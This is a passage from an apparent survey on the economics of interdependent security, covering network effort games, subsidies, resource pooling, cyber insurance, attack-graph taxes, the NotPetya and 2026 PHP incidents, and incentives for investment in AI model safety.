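The best-connected users often invest least in security. In *Interdependent Security Games on Networks under Behavioral Probability Weighting*, Hota and Sundaram (2018) extend the total-effort game to networks by making each user's protection depend on the average effort of that user and its neighbours. When all users have the same costs and judge risks correctly, those with few neighbours invest fully and those with many invest nothing. With a potential loss of 100 and a price of 8 for full effort, the cutoff falls between 11 and 12 neighbours.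 A hub with 19 neighbours who have no other connections would invest nothing, because full effort would reduce its own expected loss by only 5, less than the price. That effort would also reduce its neighbours' combined expected loss by 950.

### Network position and efficient effort

These results describe what users do without a scheme. Elliott and Golub (2021), in *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, ask instead how position affects the efforts that users could agree on. They build a benefits matrix B, whose entry B_ij is the number of units of its own effort that user i would give in return for one unit from user j. In the security game, if L_i is user i's expected loss, this is

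B_ij = a_ij L_i / (c − a_ii L_i)

The denominator is the cost to user i of one more unit of effort, minus user i's own benefit from that unit. It is positive once effort exceeds the level user i would choose for itself.

Elliott and Golub prove that when everyone makes some effort, the efforts are efficient exactly when the largest eigenvalue of B is 1. Efficient here means that no change would help one user without harming another. If the eigenvalue is above 1, everyone can gain by doing more together. For identical users, the eigenvalue is the sum of a row. For the six users with a = 2 and c = 1 from the previous section, a row adds up to 1.67 when each user's expected loss is 0.20, so all would gain from more effort. At the optimal loss of 1/7, it adds up to exactly 1.

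The eigenvalue depends on circles of benefit, in which effort eventually returns to the user who made it. A user whose effort is worth little to others can therefore be essential. Suppose users 1, 2 and 3 cannot help one another, but a unit of effort by any of them is worth three units to user 4. A unit from user 4 is worth only half a unit to each of them. User 1 could offer one unit in return for 2.5 from user 4, and both would gain. Without user 4, the other three could not make any such trade, even though user 4's effort is the least valuable of the four.

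Where protection flows only from a supplier to its customers, no such exchange of effort is possible, and the customers can repay the supplier only with money. Elliott and Golub leave such one-way networks out of their model. Their users buy one another's effort with effort of their own, at Lindahl prices, and no user can spend more than the others pay for its effort. At these prices, each user's effort equals the sum of the others' efforts, weighted by their benefits to that user:

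x_i = Σ_j B_ij x_j

Users contribute more if they benefit more from people who themselves contribute a lot. Network theorists measure this kind of dependence with eigenvector centrality. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (2016) gives similar interpretations using the dependence weights themselves, and extends them to other efficient efforts.

Elliott and Golub also show that no group of users can do better by leaving such an agreement. This is consistent with Naghizadeh and Liu's impossibility theorem because the two results assume different responses to a departure. Elliott and Golub assume that the remaining users stop all effort, whereas in Naghizadeh and Liu's exit equilibrium the remaining users continue to cooperate and the leaver benefits.

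### Computing equilibria with a neural network

For an irregular network with many different weights, a regulator would need a computer to find the equilibrium. The usual method starts from arbitrary efforts and repeatedly adjusts each user's effort in response to the others' until nothing changes. The regulator has to repeat this for every subsidy tested. The neural network in *BRAID*, which sends numbers along the links between users, maps the weights and costs to the equilibrium in one pass.

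The model imitates 12 to 20 rounds of users responding to one another. The researchers trained a separate version for each network size and type of payoff, each on 10,000 solved games. On new games with 3 to 200 users, the average error was below 0.5% when efforts added up and below 2% when they were imperfect substitutes. For 100 users, a prediction took 4.6 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 115 milliseconds for the usual method on an ordinary processor.

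Predicting the effect of a change is harder. *BRAID* estimates how efforts respond to a change in a user's costs with an error of 2% to 7%, but its error for a change in a dependence weight is 11% to 31%, so it is more useful for comparing subsidies than for deciding which connections to cut.

The neural network's main limitation for choosing whom to subsidise is that its training games were designed so that practically every user invests. When the games included many free riders, the model could still predict efforts fairly well but learned almost nothing about how those efforts respond to changes. Yet the star, the two-class network and the dominant-user network all have free riders, and so do most of their exit equilibria. The training networks also connected every pair of users with the same probability, which makes dominant users rare. In the simplest version of the game, where efforts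 add up and each unit of effort costs the same, a neural network is unnecessary if everyone invests, because the equilibrium is then the solution of a set of linear equations.

### Whom to subsidise and whom to charge

In a weighted total-effort game, a user who invests adds effort until its expected loss is c_i/a_ii. A subsidy to its neighbour does not change this figure, so when the neighbour invests more, the user invests less and remains exactly as safe as before.

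Suppose two users protect each other with weight 0.5, and each invests 2.00. If a subsidy halves user 1's price, user 1 raises its effort to 2.92 and user 2 cuts its effort to 1.54. User 2 saves $23 but still has an expected loss of $50. In the two-class network with a_1 = 2, if a subsidy leads one self-dependent user to add a unit of effort, the other seven cancel seven-eighths of it.

A subsidy to one user therefore reduces other people's risk most when those people are free riders, who have no effort to cut back. This is a reason to subsidise the dominant user, the centre of a star and Hota and Sundaram's hub, but not reliant users, even when they look badly neglected. At the optimum of the two-class network with a_2 = 0.1, another unit of effort from a reliant user would cost $50 and save the whole group only $39.51.

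Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, describes a different rule for games in which one person's effort encourages others to exert more. In those games, the best target is the person whose influence spreads furthest through the network. Using that rule in a total-effort game could send money to users whose neighbours would then reduce their own effort.

A scheme should charge users who receive protection without providing it, but the right amount depends on what they would have had without the scheme. In the two-class network, a charge above $30.38 leaves a reliant user worse off than having no scheme. The self-dependent users each gain $10.79 from moving to the optimum even if nobody pays them, so if participation is compulsory, everyone can be made better off without any payments. With a dominant user of weight 10, user 1 loses $7.01 by moving to the optimum. The other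 nine users each gain $4.50, so they could cover this loss by paying $0.78 each.

None of them would pay even $0.78 if free to leave, because a user who leaves alone takes on only about six cents of extra risk. The charge therefore has to be compulsory or come with a benefit that outsiders do not get. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* mentions one such benefit, a discount on products for users who join.

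A regulator will also know the dependence weights only approximately. Golub describes a solution for markets where firms set prices and a regulator has imperfect estimates of how each product affects the others. The regulator ignores the individual estimates and directs subsidies at broad patterns that are too strong for measurement errors to hide. In that setting, subsidies also do the most good where the patterns are strongest. In a security network, the equivalent would be to subsidise a hub that clearly protects hundreds of passive users, without working out the exact weight of each connection.

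## Paying for other users' security, and insuring them

Taxes and subsidies change the price of a user's own effort. Users might also pay for each other's protection, or buy insurance at a price that depends on how well they protect themselves. Tax schemes fail when users choose to stay out, and both of these arrangements change what a user gives up by doing so.

### Buying protection for a neighbour

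*Resource Pooling for Shared Fate* (Khalili, Zhang and Liu, 2020) models users who can invest in one another's security as well as their own. For example, a company might run security training for another company's staff. No regulator is involved.

Let x_ij be the effort that user i pays for on behalf of user j, and X_j the total effort at user j, whoever pays for it. User i's cost is

g_i = l_i − r_i X_i − X_i Σ_{j≠i} a_ij X_j + Σ_j b_j x_ij²

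Here l_i is the loss without any effort, r_i is the direct benefit of a unit of effort at user i, a_ij is the dependence weight, and b_j sets the cost of effort at user j. Without pooling, users can buy effort only for themselves.

Because efforts multiply in this model, a user's effort becomes more valuable as a neighbour's effort increases, whereas it becomes less valuable in the exponential total-effort games of the earlier sections.

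In equilibrium, user i buys

x_ii = (r_i + Σ_{j≠i} a_ij X_j) / (2b_i) for itself, and

x_ij = a_ij X_i / (2b_j) for user j.

*Incentivizing Effort in Interdependent Security Games Using Resource Pooling* (2019), an earlier version of the work, has an example with two users. User 2 depends heavily on user 1 (a_21 = 0.9), but user 1 hardly depends on user 2 (a_12 = 0.1). All other parameters are 1. The table adds the pooling equilibrium, calculated from the formulas above.

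| | Effort at user 1 | Effort at user 2 | Cost to user 1 | Cost to user 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium without pooling | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.712 | 0.450 | 1.161 |
| Optimum without pooling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| Equilibrium with pooling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.410 |

Without pooling, user 1 would lose by moving to the optimum. With pooling, user 2 pays for 0.45 of the effort at user 1, and user 1 pays for 0.05 of the effort at user 2. Khalili and colleagues prove that pooling always raises effort to the level that was optimal without it, and never leaves a user worse off than in the equilibrium without pooling.

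The pooling equilibrium can cost less than the old optimum because each payer's spending rises with the square of the effort they buy. One unit of effort at user 1 costs 1.00 if user 1 buys all of it, but only 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505, if the two users share it. The same unit at user 2 costs 0.905 instead of 1.00. These savings total 0.59, the whole difference between the last two rows. Users still invest less than the new optimum, which is higher because sharing makes effort cheaper.

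### Why users stay in the pool

Suppose user 1 stops paying for user 2, while user 2 can still pay for user 1. User 1 saves 0.0025 in spending, but its total cost rises from 0.205 to 0.241 because user 2 invests less in both of them. If user 2 stops instead, its cost rises from 0.205 to 0.409. Khalili and colleagues prove that no user gains by leaving the pool while the others stay, even if the others can still invest in that user.

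Participation is voluntary because users' efforts reinforce one another, so when one user leaves, the others do less. In the exponential games, however, the remaining users often do more to make up for the departure.

Taxes can still fail when efforts reinforce one another. In an example with 30 identical users, each has a net benefit of 0.25 at the optimum but would get 0.73 by being the only one to leave a tax scheme. Any tax scheme that kept everyone in would therefore run a deficit of at least 14.5. With pooling, each user's net benefit is about 5.69, mainly because the effort at each user costs 2.06 in total when 30 payers share it, compared with 7.50 when one pays.

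This is consistent with Naghizadeh and Liu's impossibility theorem, which rules out taxes that guarantee three aims in a given game. Pooling instead changes the game by adding a new kind of investment.

### What if outside money works less well?

An outsider may know less about a system than its owner does, so suppose that a unit of effort protects the system only half as well when an outsider buys it. In the two-user example, the total cost of the pooling equilibrium is then 1.02, about the same as the optimum without pooling. Both users still do better than they would without pooling, so the benefit does not depend on assuming that outsiders' effort is as effective as the owner's.

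The cost assumption matters much more. Separate cost curves are reasonable if effort gets more expensive because each company's own staff are short of time, but not if it gets more expensive because the easy fixes are made first, since an outsider cannot install the same cheap patch again.

Suppose instead that each user's security effort carries a single bill, equal to the square of the total effort there, and that the payers split it in proportion to the effort they buy. The total cost is then 1.128, only slightly below the 1.161 without pooling. User 1 cuts its own effort from 0.54 to 0.49 because user 2 is helping, and user 2's cost rises from 0.450 to 0.474, so user 2 would rather leave the pool.

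Pooling would also achieve little in the star network, where a unit of effort always costs $50. Without a scheme, the centre already invests until another unit would save each user exactly $50. The leaves could share the cost, but none of them would gain by paying for more effort.

Pooling with everyone is unrealistic in a large network, so Khalili and colleagues also consider pools limited to communities. In one example, ten users form five pairs, with a dependence weight of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs. By their formulas, the total net benefit is 4.1 without pooling, 12.2 if each pair pools and 91.3 if everyone does. The highest possible total without pooling is 12.5. Most of the gain requires cooperation between users who depend only slightly on each other. The communities are fixed, so the model does not show which ones users would join.

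### How a premium can reward effort

*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) reports that in most models insurance gives users no extra incentive to protect themselves, and that they may buy it instead of investing in security. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) reports that in practice insurers increasingly require preventive measures or include security services in the contract. Small firms without their own experts can leave prevention to the insurer or its partner.

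Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu (2018), in *Designing Cyber Insurance Policies*, study an insurer that seeks profit and customers who are free to refuse. Before setting the premium, the insurer audits each customer's security, a step called pre-screening. The audit result equals the customer's effort x plus a random error with variance σ². The contract has a base premium p, a discount d for each unit of audited effort, and a share k of losses that the insurer covers. A risk-averse customer chooses effort to minimise

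p + (c − d)x + (1 − k)μ(x) + ½γ[(1 − k)²λ(x) + d²σ²]

where μ(x) and λ(x) are the mean and variance of the loss, c is the price of effort and γ measures risk aversion. The discount makes effort cheaper, while cover makes it less valuable. Audit errors make the premium unpredictable, and the customer's dislike of this grows with the square of the discount. An insurer with poor audits therefore cannot simply offer a larger discount.

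Suppose a user has $1,000 at stake and pays $50 per unit of effort. With x units of effort, the expected loss is $1,000 × exp(−x). Because the user dislikes risk, each uninsured dollar of expected loss feels like $1.50.

| Contract | Effort | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 3.40 | $33 |
| 60% cover, no discount | 2.26 | $104 |
| 60% cover, $30 discount per unit | 3.18 | $42 |
| Full cover, perfect audit | 3.00 | $50 |

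The last contract is the most profitable for the insurer, but it leaves security worse than it would be without insurance. Part of an uninsured user's effort comes from fear of an unusually large loss, and full cover removes that fear. Khalili and colleagues prove that the most profitable contract never raises the effort of a lone user, even if audits are perfect.

### Selling one user's effort to another

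The result can change when two users depend on each other. Both then invest too little, but an insurer that audits both can promise each that the other will invest more. Khalili and colleagues call this selling commitment, and show that it creates a market even for customers who do not mind risk and would never buy insurance alone.

Suppose two users have the same stakes and costs as above, and each gets 0.8 units of protection from a unit of the other's effort. If both are risk-neutral, each bears a cost of $133 without insurance and $127 at the optimum, so the insurer can earn up to about $6 from each. If both are risk-averse, as in the table, perfect audits and full cover raise each user's effort from 1.89 to 1.99 and reduce the expected loss from $33 to $28. In this example, insurance improves security only if the dependence weight is above 0.5. Below that, removing users' fear of loss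 lowers their effort by more than commitment raises it.

Interdependence can also give the insurer too much power over its customers. Suppose one of the risk-averse users refuses insurance, and the insurer offers the other the most profitable contract for a lone customer. The insured user's effort falls to 0.76, and the uninsured user bears a cost of $190, counting their dislike of risk, compared with $144 if neither had insurance. The insurer could therefore charge prices that leave both users worse off than if neither had insurance, and neither would gain by refusing alone.

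With more users, refusing may become attractive again, because the others keep the network safe, as they did for identical users who left the Externality mechanism. To get optimal effort from such a group, an insurer would have to give up much of what it earns from taking on their risk.

Interdependence also exposes an insurer to losses that start in other people's systems. Liu (2019), in a presentation on cyber-insurance, described the further danger that many policyholders depend on one service provider. An incident at that provider can interrupt all their businesses and lead them to file claims at the same time. Auditing only the policyholders does not remove this risk.

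### Who stays uninsured

*A Principal-Agent Mean-Field Game Model of Insurance with Risk Interdependence* (Cohen, He and Liu, 2026) extends the model to a population of users who differ in risk aversion, cost of effort and how accurately an insurer can audit them. A mean-field model treats the population as so large that no single user affects the average. A user's loss depends on its own effort plus a dependence weight times the average effort of all users, insured or not.

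Each user takes the average effort as given and compares its cost inside the contract with its cost outside. In simulations with 5,000 users, more bought insurance when they were more risk-averse or effort cost them more, and fewer did when audits were less accurate. Stronger dependence slightly reduced participation because uninsured users also benefit from the average effort.

The simulated contract has a base premium of 4, a discount of 0.2 per unit of effort and 60% cover. For a user with a risk aversion of 3, an audit error with a standard deviation of 1 is as bad as an extra charge of 0.06. If the standard deviation is 5, the equivalent charge is 1.50. Some users who have low risk aversion and find effort easy would refuse this contract even with perfect audits. This is awkward for security policy, because those who find effort easy are often the ones who should do more.

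An insurer can attract more kinds of customers by offering a choice of contracts. Very risk-averse users may choose a contract with high cover and a high premium, while others choose a cheaper one with less cover. In the simulations, the insurer earned more by offering two contracts instead of one, but adding further contracts brought only modest gains. Higher profit does not necessarily mean better security.

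Cohen and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for any contract, but they prove uniqueness only for weak dependence, where the weight is below a threshold of at most one third. Their simulations use a weight of 1, which is outside that range. They found only one equilibrium in each reported case, but a different population could have several, and the same contract might then produce high or low effort.

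### Which participation test each scheme passes

Papers use the names of the participation conditions differently. The next table translates them into the terms used here.

| Scheme | Name in the paper | Alternative to taking part | Condition it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource pooling | Voluntary participation | Leaving alone while the others pool | Voluntary participation |
| Mean-field insurance | Individual rationality | Staying out alone, with average effort unchanged | Voluntary participation, for those who join |
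| Attack-graph taxes, if low enough | Voluntary participation | Nobody takes part | Individual rationality |
| 2026 balanced-budget mechanism | Individual rationality | A baseline equilibrium, such as the one without transfers | Individual rationality |

The impossibility theorem does not rule out insurance, because an insurer does not have to reach the social optimum or attract everyone. The insurer can also charge for taking on risk, a service that has no value in Naghizadeh and Liu's model.

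### Taxes on attack graphs

*TASHAROK* (Abdallah, Woods and colleagues, 2022) applies the Pivotal and Externality mechanisms to attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder can take from one system to the next. Several defenders have fixed security budgets that they can spend on making particular steps harder. The attacker takes the path most likely to succeed.

Suppose four defenders own one system each, in a chain that the attacker must go through in order. Each has $1,000 at stake and one unit of budget, and each unit spent on a step multiplies the attacker's chance of getting past it by exp(−1). At the optimum, all four spend their budgets on the first step, and the attacker has a 1.8% chance of reaching each system. In the equilibrium without a scheme, each defends the step into its own system, and the attacker's chances of reaching the four systems are 36.8%, 13.5%, 5.0% and 1.8%,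 in order. To move from that equilibrium to the optimum, the first three defenders would pay taxes of up to $350, $117 and $31, and the fourth would pay nothing.

These limits are much too high if a defender can leave alone. If the other three keep their budgets on the first step, the leaver can spend its own unit on the path to its system and face a risk of only 1.8%, so it would pay nothing to stay. The first defender is more vulnerable, because the others could move their spending to the second step without harming themselves.

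Abdallah and colleagues also state that no reliable tax scheme can guarantee the optimum without a deficit, even if participation need not be voluntary. Their examples do not establish this, because they show only that one scheme, the Pivotal mechanism, runs a deficit in their model. In a network with two entry points and three defenders, each with $1,000 at stake and two units of budget, the mechanism pays each defender $171. That calculation also assumes that a defender who leaves stops spending altogether.

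Their example of a deficit under the Externality mechanism treats two prices as if they could vary independently. In the version Naghizadeh and Liu use, the prices users pay for any one effort must sum to zero, so the taxes in the example do too. A compulsory scheme with a balanced budget therefore remains possible, as it was in the star.

The paper's case studies also raise the question of whether taxes are needed at all. The next table shows the total expected loss without a scheme as a multiple of the total expected loss at the optimum.

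| System | Defenders who judge risks correctly | Defenders who misjudge them strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation and vehicle charging | 1.0 | 3 |
| Industrial control | 2.3 | 180 |
| Online shop | 1.04 | 450 |
| Internet telephony | 1.7 | 390 |

Nearly all of the potential gain comes from correcting defenders' mistakes about where to spend, so advice or shared planning might achieve much of that gain without taxes. Abdallah and colleagues find that defenders who misjudge risks would accept higher taxes because they have more to gain from the scheme, but this assumes they recognise the gain.

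### A balanced budget without losers

In *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) design transfers that always sum to zero and leave nobody worse off than in a baseline equilibrium. Their examples concern research partnerships and competing firms, not security.

The regulator chooses a target for everyone's actions. Each user's transfer has three parts. A linear part gives users an incentive to move towards the target, and a quadratic part can keep them from drifting away from it. Both are zero once everyone reaches the target, leaving a fixed payment that compensates users who would otherwise be worse off. Users need to know only their own payoffs, and they adjust their actions gradually while the regulator updates the transfers.

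These aims are compatible in the star, where the leaves could compensate the centre and still be better off than without a scheme. But a leaf would refuse to pay its share if it could leave while the others stayed. Yan and colleagues argue that companies may withdraw if a scheme makes them worse off, but their condition does not prevent a company from withdrawing if it expects the scheme to continue without it.

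The star is only an analogy, because the proofs allow actions to take any value, but security effort cannot be negative. The Externality mechanism already achieves both aims in the star, so the main addition is a way to guide users towards the target over time.

The mechanism also allows a regulator to give some users more weight than others, which can backfire. The transfers only move money between users, so the group's total payoff at the target must be at least as high as in the baseline. If the regulator favours one user so strongly that the two totals are equal, there is no gain to share, and every user, including the favoured one, ends up exactly as well off as in the baseline.

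## Suppliers on whom many firms depend

The star network and the dominant user are simplified versions of a supplier whose security protects everyone who relies on it. They can be compared with real suppliers in three cases: malware that stopped work at several large companies in 2017, two flaws in the software behind most websites in 2026, and the AI models that many firms now build their products on.

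### NotPetya inside a company

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware that made infected computers unusable. The attackers had planted a backdoor in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used for tax reporting. The malware entered multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries and then spread through their networks worldwide.

Within a company, defending against NotPetya was close to a pure weakest-link problem. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw that let the malware spread, but NotPetya could infect one unpatched computer, collect passwords from its memory and use them to enter patched ones. Isolation helped. The advertising group WPP, whose systems were not fully integrated, reported costs of $15 million, while the drug maker Merck reported $670 million.

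### Losses among customers and suppliers

Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, studied how NotPetya affected firms that traded with its victims. They identified eight listed companies that the attack hit directly, including Merck, FedEx and the shipping company Maersk, and used a database of trading relationships to find 233 of their customers and 320 of their suppliers. Using data from 2014 to 2018, they compared these customers and suppliers, before and after the attack, with unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry and country. The table gives the change in annual operating profit as a percentage of the firm's assets.

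| Group | Change in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All customers of hit firms | −1.3 | 0.6 |
| Customers with one to four suppliers in the hit firm's industry | −2.9 | 1.2 |
| Customers with five or more | +0.2 | 0.9 |
| Suppliers of hit firms | −0.5 | 0.4 |

The drop for customers is about a quarter of the median firm's profit. Customers lost more when the hit supplier spent heavily on research, which suggests that its product was specialised and hard to replace. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on suppliers or on the customers' own customers.

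Having several suppliers is a form of self-insurance, and customers seem to have sought more of it after the attack. Within six months they had formed 13% to 15% more new relationships in the hit supplier's industry than comparable firms had, and in 2018 they were more likely to drop the hit supplier.

The study estimates the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the hit firms reported. The journal version, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva's *Pirates without borders* (2023), repeats the four-fold figure. This total is much less certain than the results in the table. The paper's summary statistics yield $7.3 billion if customers lost 1.3% of their profits, but the estimated loss is equal to 1.3% of their assets, which would come to about $118 billion a year. That is probably far too high, because the estimate gives every customer equal weight, while the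 largest quarter of them own about 80% of the assets. Some of the lost profit may also have gone to rivals, in which case the economy lost less than the customers did.

If the $7.3 billion estimate is right, the firms directly hit bore about a fifth of the combined loss. In the exponential model, a supplier that considered only its own fifth would put in about 1.6 units too little effort and leave expected losses five times as high as they should be. The real shortfall is presumably smaller, because customers can pay more for a reliable supplier and leave an unreliable one.

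### Dependence weights and the NotPetya data

A customer's dependence weight on a supplier reflects two quantities:

customer's saving from one unit of the supplier's effort = fall in the chance of an outage × customer's loss from an outage

The study estimates only the second, as an average over many customers. To estimate the first, researchers would need to know how much each supplier spent on security and how much that spending reduced its risk. Crosignani and colleagues deliberately do not rely on differences in suppliers' security. Their method works because the attack was unrelated to anything the customers had done.

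Relative weights are easier to estimate. The fall in the chance of an outage is the same for all of a supplier's customers, so it cancels out in comparisons between them. The data can therefore show that customers with few alternatives depend more on a supplier than those with many, although the two groups may also differ in other ways. The data also suggest that customers depend more on their suppliers than suppliers do on their customers, but this is an average over different firms, and the estimate for suppliers is too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss.

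The data cannot identify self-dependence, because they do not include the customers' own security spending. They also do not fully separate the ways harm spreads between firms. In slides on the study, also titled *Pirates without Borders*, Gofman (2020) distinguishes lost sales, reduced trade credit and the spread of malware between firms' computers. The importance of alternative suppliers suggests that missed deliveries are the main cause of harm. If so, the estimates provide little evidence of how far better security at a supplier would keep malware out of its customers' systems.

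### A fix that every website had to install

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. On 20 October 2026, its maintainers warned of two critical flaws and released fixes the next day. An attacker could use the flaws to run malicious code on a server without logging in, according to Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026). Operators took hundreds of sites offline, as Greig (2026) reported in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*.

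The maintainers resemble a dominant user, since one fix can protect millions of sites. They may also have done too little, as the model predicts for a dominant user who counts only its own losses. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem since 2024. Another possible explanation is that the maintainers misjudged the risk. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, the bugs went unfixed because they did not seem exploitable, until a security team built working attacks with the help of AI.

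Unlike the users who rely on a dominant user, a website could not sit back once the maintainers had acted. It had to install the fix. It also could not do the maintainers' work itself: Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes a PHP developer who said that upgrading was the only remedy. Each site's loss therefore depends on the lower of two efforts, the maintainers' effort x_0 and its own effort x_i:

f_i(x) = exp(−min(x_0, x_i))

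Each site has its own weakest link. One site's failure to update does not usually expose the others, unless they share a server or attackers use the hijacked site against them.

Suppose ten sites each have $1,000 at stake, effort costs $50 per unit for everyone, and the maintainers bear none of the loss. The maintainers then do nothing, and the sites lose $10,000 in total. At the optimum, the maintainers and each of the ten sites put in 2.90 units of effort, and the total cost is $2,145. Covering the $145 cost of the maintainers' effort is enough to reach this outcome, because each site then gains by matching that effort. Subsidizing only the sites would have no effect. Under total effort, by contrast, paying one user to do more leads others to do less.

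Many sites did not match the maintainers' effort. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers ran outdated versions. PHP 8.1 and older versions no longer receive updates, so the fix did nothing for sites that still used them. For those sites, the dependence weight on the maintainers' work was zero until they upgraded.

Releasing a fix may have increased the risk to sites that did not install it, because attackers can study a fix to find the flaw. Arghire dates the first attempts to 17 October and the start of mass activity to shortly after the release. News of the flaws had spread by then, so the fix may not have caused the increase. If it did, it violated the basic model's assumption that more effort by one user never increases another's loss.

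Within a single organisation, the case looks more like an ordinary weakest-link problem. The analyst Sanabria points out that old routers, storage devices and other office equipment also run PHP, so a company that has updated its website may still be vulnerable through these devices. He considers them a low risk as long as they are not exposed to untrusted networks.

Intermediaries reduce the number of people who have to act. Malwarebytes advised administrators to get the updated software from their hosting company or operating system vendor. A hosting company that updates its servers protects all the sites on them, which makes it a dominant user on a smaller scale. The internet company Cloudflare also released temporary protections for some of its customers.

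The outcome does not show how much the patching achieved. Whittaker wrote that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported much the same. But Sanabria also credited luck, because the flaws were very hard to exploit and the public attack programs did not work. Irei (2026) was still asking in December, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, whether the industry had overreacted.

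### Shared investment in the safety of AI models

Unlike a website owner, who cannot write their own PHP fix, a firm that builds a product on an AI model can do some of the safety training itself. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that supplies m competing firms. For example, a travel agency might use the provider's model for a chatbot and lose customers if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations.

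The provider trains the model on n units of safety data, and firm i adds k_i units of its own. The combined level of safety investment at firm i is

k_i + n^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data are less useful to a firm than data about its own business. The firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/(k_i + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents when the combined level is 1, and β governs how quickly training reduces that cost. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents. The provider gains from safety because it can charge higher fees for a safer model.

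A firm pays λ per unit of data, and A measures how much its profit falls when its unit cost rises. It adds data until the combined level reaches

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

If the provider supplies more, the firms supply less, and the combined level stays at k_m. The firms stop investing only when n^ρ exceeds k_m, and the provider alone then determines safety.

Suppose there are ten firms, ρ is 0.5, β is 1, bA is 100 and data cost 1 per unit for everyone. Each firm wants a combined level of 10. If the provider has supplied 6.25 units, one more unit would replace 0.2 units at each firm and save them 2 in total, twice what it costs. But if the provider receives only half of that saving in fees, it has no reason to supply more. Its 6.25 units contribute 2.5 to the combined level, and each firm adds 7.5. The cheapest way to reach 10 is for the provider to supply 25 units and each firm 5.

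The provider invests too little because each firm negotiates its fee separately, after the provider has already spent the money. Free riding is not the cause, since the provider can refuse access to a firm that does not pay, whereas nobody can withhold the protection in a security network.

### Rules and subsidies for providers and firms

The next table applies Tsoy's formulas to this example, assuming subscription fees. The last column includes any part of the cost that a subsidy covers.

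| Policy | Provider's data | Data added by each firm | Combined level | Total cost of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 7.5 | 10 | 80 |
| Provider must supply at least 25 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 74 |
| Provider must supply at least 144 | 144 | 0 | 12 | 143 |
| Firms must reach a combined level of 12 | 6.25 | 9.5 | 12 | 100 |
| Subsidy for half the provider's cost | 25 | 5 | 10 | 74 |
| Subsidy for half of each firm's cost | 1.6 | 12.9 | 14.1 | 129 |

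A moderate rule for the provider saves money but makes nobody safer, because the firms cut their own investment by as much as the provider adds. The subsidy to the provider has the same effect. To raise safety through the provider alone, a regulator has to set the standard so high that the firms stop investing, which is expensive here and might drive the provider out of the market. A rule for the firms reaches the same safety level of 12 at a lower cost. The subsidy to the firms raises safety most, although it leads the provider to invest less. In markets where the firms already invest nothing, it is better to subsidise the provider.

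Tsoy also finds that competition pushes firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer firm takes business from its rivals. If the ten firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), industry profit is highest at a combined level of 5. Including the benefit to consumers as buyers raises the best level to about 9.7, just below the 10 that the firms choose. Neither figure includes direct harm to consumers from accidents, so these results don't justify less safety.

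If the firms and the provider can also negotiate over the firms' own investment, shifting existing liability from the firms to the provider would change only the fees. For the two builders of a wall, who paid the fine mattered a great deal because they had no contract that let them pass it on.

In Tsoy's model, the weight on the provider's data falls as it supplies more, so the combined level is not quite a weighted sum. One further unit from the provider is worth 0.2 units of a firm's own data when n is 6.25, but only 0.1 when n is 25. The provider and the firms should therefore share the work, whereas in the star only the centre should invest. The firms also harm one another by competing, which the security games leave out. The model covers only fairly small, frequent errors, not catastrophic failures.

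### How a weak standard can lower safety

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never reduces safety, but Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that one can. In their simplest game, a provider brings an AI model to safety level s_0 at a cost of s_0². A specialist, the firm that adapts the model for a particular use, then raises it to s_1 at a cost of (s_1 − s_0)². The two share the product's revenue, which equals s_1. If either refuses to take part, both get nothing.

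Suppose they share the revenue equally. Without regulation, the provider chooses 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. The specialist would add the same amount to any model, so if the provider did less, the final product would be less safe and both would earn less.

If a regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 that the two reach without a standard, the provider can invest nothing and leave the specialist to meet the standard alone. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it complies. The provider loses almost no revenue and saves its entire cost. The table gives the results for several standards.

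| Minimum standard | Provider's level | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.25 for the provider, 0.49 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
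| 0.50 for the provider, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, standards that apply only to the specialist reduce safety if they lie between 0.375 and 0.50. Lower standards have no effect, and somewhat higher ones increase safety. The harmful range is narrower if the provider gets less of the revenue. At a share of 20%, it starts at 0.45. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful range exists whenever both sides receive part of the revenue.

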